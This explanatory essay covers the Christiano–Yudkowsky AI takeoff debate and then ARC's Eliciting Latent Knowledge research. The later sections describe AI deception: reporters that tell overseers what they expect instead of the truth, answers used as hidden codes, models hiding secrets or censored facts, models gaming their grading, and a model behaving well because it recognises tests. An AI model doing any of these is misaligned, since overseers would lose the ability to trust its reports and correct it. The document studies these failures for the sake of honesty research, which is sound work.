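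AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was the most disputed case. Christiano pointed out that Go programs had been gaining about one "stone" of playing strength a year since 1980, so AlphaGo reached the top human level only a little ahead of the trend. He estimated that its successors were much further ahead, at first by about five years and later by about ten. He attributed the jump to how few people had worked on Go before a large laboratory took it up. Yudkowsky suspected that anyone can find a smooth trend afterward, and didn't remember anyone announcing a year beforehand that AI would soon challenge the champions.

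Christiano expected sudden jumps in neglected fields, but fewer of them as a field attracted more money and researchers. Yudkowsky replied that real industries seldom search for improvements thoroughly enough to rule out jumps. Even with a trillion dollars going into AI, he argued, the dangerous system could be an odd prototype that few people had invested in.

A side dispute was about whether comparisons with brains can predict when AGI will arrive. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI from quantities such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime. She combined this with forecasts of chip prices and budgets to get a median date of around 2050. Yudkowsky answered with a fictional dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, arguing that such methods are uninformative. He had already criticised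 the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers with human-level power would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky took 2010 as the implied date for AGI, while Cotra thought Moravec meant readers to look at the $1,000 machines. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended both forecasts in December 2021. According to MIRI's index, he argued that Moravec's predictions look good in hindsight, and that Cotra's report gives a soft upper bound on the date and does not assume today's methods. Progress since then makes 2050 look late as a best guess, but it is compatible with 2050 as a soft upper bound.

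### Why they struggled to find a bet

Yudkowsky kept saying that events took people like Christiano by surprise. Christiano found this unfair and offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky named. But Yudkowsky's confident claims were about the final phase of AI progress, and until then he would forecast most things as Christiano would, by extending the trend. Each man also thought the present fit his own theory. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even in a bet on economic growth, "you don't get to win until doom".

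Christiano and Yudkowsky tried applying their views to Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. In November they turned to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. They discussed an outside estimate that the previous method would have needed about four times as much play. Yudkowsky thought such a jump might falsify Christiano's view of present-day AI. Christiano replied that the field had made similar gains in earlier years and that few people worked in it. Important applications that came from clever ideas in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view.

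Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on some signs to watch for. Yudkowsky said that a $50 billion investment in one model would be slight evidence for Christiano's view, and $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence. Christiano said he would be surprised if, a few years on, a single clever idea helped more than quadrupling the computing power. He also gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought that order of events fit his own view better.

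### The Olympiad bet

The one numerical bet came out of the comments under the September log and concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which secondary-school students face six problems over two days. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at about 1% by 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. He then looked at past contest papers and saw that four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, so he raised his figure for gold to 8%. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem at any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave gold a chance of at least 16%.

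Christiano fixed the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He scored it by comparing the probabilities that the two men had given to whatever happened:

- If an AI won gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, which is one bit of credit to Yudkowsky.
- If none did: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095, which is about an eighth of a bit to Christiano.

A bit is a factor of two, so on this scoring, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Yudkowsky would lose little trust if there were no gold medal, because he also thought one unlikely. Christiano later moved the remark about doubling trust to a footnote, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

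He also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. The increases would be somewhat smaller if AI won gold only in some years and could not solve the hardest problems. He did not think the bet would provide much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because so little money had gone into theorem proving.

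In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", which meant that Yudkowsky had won his bit.

Christiano's other forecast held. His rule counts problem 6 as the hardest, unless problem 6 is geometry, or problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra, in which case it counts problem 3. The second exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Without that exception, Christiano would have had more difficulty defending his forecast, although AlphaProof also took days on work for which contestants get hours. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved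 it. Yudkowsky had given no figure for the hardest problem, so this result doesn't favor Christiano over him.

The gold medals may also have been partly due to luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, the US team's coach, on which 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or lower, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems that easy. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that the medals mainly showed reliability, because each model wrote five proofs without gaps in a single attempt.

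That is a good argument about how much AI improved between spring and summer 2025. It is a weaker defense of Christiano's 8% forecast, which he made in 2021, before the abilities that Epoch AI took for granted existed. He had also raised his estimate to account for the chance that one of the four papers might be easy.

### The record to late 2026

Investment has grown as Christiano imagined, with a boom in chip manufacturing that pushed up the price of its inputs. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the available memory-chip capacity, and the market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 as a result,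 according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026). The strongest systems were also developed from the language models that attracted most of the money, not from a neglected prototype. Yudkowsky had allowed for this but thought it less typical of how technology develops.

The wider economy looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to census figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. AI has proved major open theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but there is no sign of sustained economic growth near 7%. Yudkowsky had put the chance of such a proof before the end of the world at 40%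 if the end was about five years away, and 65% if it was further off. Christiano had put the chance at one in three, so the proof would favor Yudkowsky by between a quarter of a bit and one bit. Two days after giving his estimate, Christiano said that such a proof would not surprise him much, so the proof is better evidence about the order of events than about the danger.

Other developments fit both accounts. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would pass through the human range faster and faster, and Christiano had predicted that this would take years, not decades. Training models to reason at length, as DeepSeek did, may be the kind of large gain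 from one idea that Christiano said would surprise him. But he measured such gains by how much extra computing the old method would need to match the new one, and he had warned that this would be hard to settle if the old method could never match it.

The automation of AI research bears most directly on their disagreement. Christiano expected it to happen gradually, while Yudkowsky thought that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the world has ended. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Epoch AI found a clearer limit in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), when it asked two models to invent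 a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. So far, automation has been partial and uneven, as Christiano described, with no sign of a threshold, though Yudkowsky would not expect one to be visible in advance.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is narrow support for such a large claim.

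If they are right, Christiano's output test would be hard to pass. Suppose the first one-year doubling began in 2029, and the world economy grew 3% in both 2025 and 2026. To complete a four-year doubling before then, it would have to grow about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. But failing the test would not prove that AI had advanced suddenly. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that the AI-driven part of the economy could accelerate for years while remaining too small to affect the total much. Total output would then surge only at the end, even if AI had improved steadily.

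Christiano's timelines have shortened considerably. In 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. He can hold these views and still expect a gradual takeoff. In September 2021 he gave perhaps a 50% chance that he would be alarmed by the state of alignment as AGI approached, while not expecting a fast takeoff. His story that spring about corrupted sensors ended in catastrophe after years of gradual progress.

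## How could an AI be made to report what it knows, and has anyone solved it?

In Christiano's story of corrupted sensors, machines learned to show good news to the people watching them. A model that can predict what a rigged camera will show must have some information about the rigging, so perhaps people can train it to report that information. That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, ELK for short. Researchers have since got language models to reveal some hidden facts, but nobody has solved the problem in the general form ARC posed.

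### The vault and the diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building that guards a diamond. An AI operates the building's machinery in sequences too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate how good the forecast footage looks, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose forecast would score best.

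This search favours any plan whose forecast ends with a diamond on the screen, even one in which a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. Extra cameras might catch the thief, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI could find ways to fool them. They wanted to question the predictor instead. Developers would give it a second output, the reporter, which would use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

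People can train the reporter on cases they understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and its tampering is obvious. But two different reporters would get all of these cases right. One, the direct translator, finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

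| What the thief does | What the camera shows | Label people can give | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to get in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Puts up a picture that nobody can detect | Diamond | No reliable label | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Both reporters answer the first two rows correctly, so training on those labels doesn't favor either one. They disagree only about the picture, which is the case that matters. If people mistakenly label some pictures as real diamonds, the human simulator scores better because it repeats their mistakes.

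To make the two reporters precise, Christiano and colleagues imagined that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which ones depend on which. The person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might record what occupies each point in space. The report calls such a difference in basic concepts an ontology mismatch, and most of its hard cases depend on one. The direct translator would have to check every point and convert the result into the person's terms. The human simulator copies over only the footage and the actions, then reasons as the person would.

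### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC's method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker tries to defeat it. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, even though the model has the right information. One such world is enough to defeat the strategy, and it can be unlikely as long as it is consistent. The builder can then argue that the world is impossible or propose a new strategy.

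One proposal is to stage thefts. The person who puts up the picture knows that the diamond is gone and can label the example correctly, even if it fools everyone watching. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would pass every staged test but fail when the AI used a trick based on physics that no person understands.

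Before people label anything, AI assistants could teach them the missing physics. As a counterexample to this strategy, Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might need far more computing power to train. ARC wanted a solution that needed only slightly more computing power than the unsafe system, so that developers would have little reason to skip it. Within that limit, the predictor might still know things that its overseers had no time to learn.

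If labels cannot separate the reporters, training could favour one because of how it works inside. One option is to penalise complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. This could fail because the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the complexity of the simulated person stays the same. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the rules for recognising a diamond could become more complicated than the simulated person.

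A penalty on computing time works somewhat better. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can reuse that work, while the human simulator has to infer it again from the footage. But in a predictor with ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer could take a lot of computation, and simulating a person might take little unless the training questions required very hard reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would give the direct translator the advantage.

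Another strategy is to penalize the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. A predictor should compute what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The human simulator needs the finished footage, so it should incur a larger penalty. For example, if the thief's picture tears some time after the theft, the simulator needs that part of the forecast too, because a viewer would notice the tear. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft.

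The breaker imagines a careful thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers at that point that the diamond is safe finishes sooner than an honest one, so the penalty for slowness favors the dishonest reporter.

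### Does the worst case matter?

Nobody knows whether real AI systems will resemble the breaker's worlds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged this in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited others to try the problem. In the report, ARC replies that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, perhaps too quickly for anyone to develop another. Weaker systems might give little warning. Working on paper also lets researchers try many ideas in the time it takes to run one experiment. Even an unsuccessful search would show experimenters which failures to look for.

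This is a good reason for some people to work on the worst case, but a counterexample shows only that a strategy could fail, so it remains unclear how often ordinary training would go wrong. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

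### The prize

ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for proposals that arrived before 15 February 2022. Entrants could win without solving ELK. For $5,000, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already described. ARC kept the top prize for a proposal it had not considered that was either especially promising or could be broken only with a new idea. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest was mostly a way for ARC, then made up of Christiano and Xu, to find recruits.

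The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC had a counterexample for each main family of winning ideas.

The most popular idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The truth should be more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses its answers as a code. If nobody can check what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, the reporter can describe it in whatever way gives the second AI the most information. It is also hard to check whether someone has secretly tampered with the camera, so the reporter can use that answer in its code too.

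Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the contest's first round according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, proposed that small changes in the world should produce only small changes in the answers. ARC illustrated this with a thief who takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator abruptly switches to reporting that the diamond is safe, and a penalty on such jumps would catch it. The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because inserting "not" changes a sentence very little but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

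Other winners suggested training a series of reporters alongside increasingly powerful predictors. The first reporter might be honest because its predictor is simple, and small updates might keep the later ones honest. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. But a predictor may start to use an entirely new way of modelling the world. Translating the new part of its model could be harder than simulating a person, so the reporter might be honest about some things while imitating people about others. Proposals that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read mostly failed because of a version of the careful thief.

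The contest results are some evidence that ARC had not missed an easy answer, since so many people arrived at the same ideas. They are weaker evidence that the problem has no answer, because the contest lasted only weeks and ARC judged entries against the most difficult worlds it could choose.

### Finding hidden knowledge in language models

Researchers working with real models began with an easier version of the problem. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that separates true statements from false ones. Instead of labels, they relied on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, showed that many features other than truth also satisfy this condition, so the method can find the wrong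 one. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues then trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations could usually still recover the right answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, returned to the original problem and stated it mathematically. Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is there, and let o be what the AI observes. An answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

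Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o),

where the probabilities are the AI's own. In other words, an honest AI gives its best guess. An evaluation simulator, their version of the human simulator, gives the evaluator's best guess instead.

Friedl and colleagues proved two results about these simulators. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided it does not favor some equally capable AIs over others. The second result is close to a formal statement of the vault problem and, like ARC's counterexamples, gives no probability of failure. It also does not cover methods that look inside the model and select for honest mechanisms, which ARC suspected in 2022 that a solution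 would need. The proof assumes that people and AI share concepts, so the problem can arise without an ontology mismatch.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under many levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center discussed a similar idea in 2022, after its contest, in which each label would be tagged with how careful the evaluator had been. It worried that a model would just learn how each kind of evaluator produces labels, and would behave badly when asked to answer for an evaluator who took more care than any of them had taken.

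Other recent experiments test whether outsiders can extract a secret from a model that is hiding it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, but refuses to reveal it. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. These models had 9 billion or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and a smaller model with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters tried to guess each secret.

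In the best method, which was also one of the simplest, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a similar method, the model wrote the user's next message. When the researchers questioned the models directly, these two methods led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The tests differed in difficulty, because the guesser had five tries at an instruction and only two genders to choose between. Both methods worked much less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed it in English, though asking for it in another language helped.

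Tools that read the models' activations also helped, though less. A model may not need to represent its secret to refuse a question, which leaves little for these tools to find. An earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues overstated how well the tools worked, because the training data contained little besides the secret and so left unusually clear traces in the activations. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations.

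*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) covers a more realistic case, because nobody planted the secrets for the experiment. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models with downloadable weights, has correct information about some sensitive topics but has learned to conceal it. Three methods worked best at getting truthful answers: starting the model's reply for it, showing it a few example answers, and training it further to be honest. The best methods also worked on more powerful open models. For detecting lies, asking a language model to judge the answers worked almost as well as the researchers thought possible. Classifiers that read activations did about as well and took less computation.

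These methods could help people check AI that does alignment research, as Ngo hoped AI would, but they do not solve ELK's worst case. The researchers in both experiments could tell which methods worked because they already knew the right answers, whereas nobody can label the case that matters in the vault. The successful methods also worked by getting around the models' tendency to withhold information. A human simulator would readily answer that the diamond was safe, and writing the first few words of its answer would not change that.

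### ARC's search for explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved from training reporters to explaining why neural networks behave as they do. Suppose researchers could explain that the predictor usually forecasts an image of a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. They could then look for forecasts that show a diamond for some other reason, even if they could not understand the thief's trick. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. One of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and that ARC had mostly set it aside for now.

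ARC is trying to estimate how a network behaves without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. The same researcher gives an example from number theory. Suppose someone tests 1,000 of the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Ordinary sampling would put the share for the whole range at 52%. ARC's approach starts from a reason to expect 50% and treats the untested numbers as independent of the tested ones. The 20 extra cases therefore don't change the estimate for the untested numbers, and the estimate for the whole range stays at almost exactly 50%. The same caution would matter for an AI that behaved well in every test because it recognised the tests.

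In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) organised its work around the matching sampling principle, a conjecture it introduced in *Competing with sampling*. The conjecture is that for any network design, some estimate based on the network's structure does at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network, but trained networks are harder. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton described tests on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat simple sampling but did worse than the best methods that did not use them.

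ARC also needs a way to describe the structure that training adds to a network, and its researcher knew of no non-trivial example that ARC fully understood. The structure might even be hidden in a finished network. Some contest entries had failed because a human simulator could be scrambled until nobody could recognise it by inspection. ARC therefore plans to watch a network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objected that an explanation of why a model performs well might leave out its scheming, because the scheming contributes nothing to its performance.

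Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and described ARC's work as a backup for that case. The work assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thought less likely than not. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.
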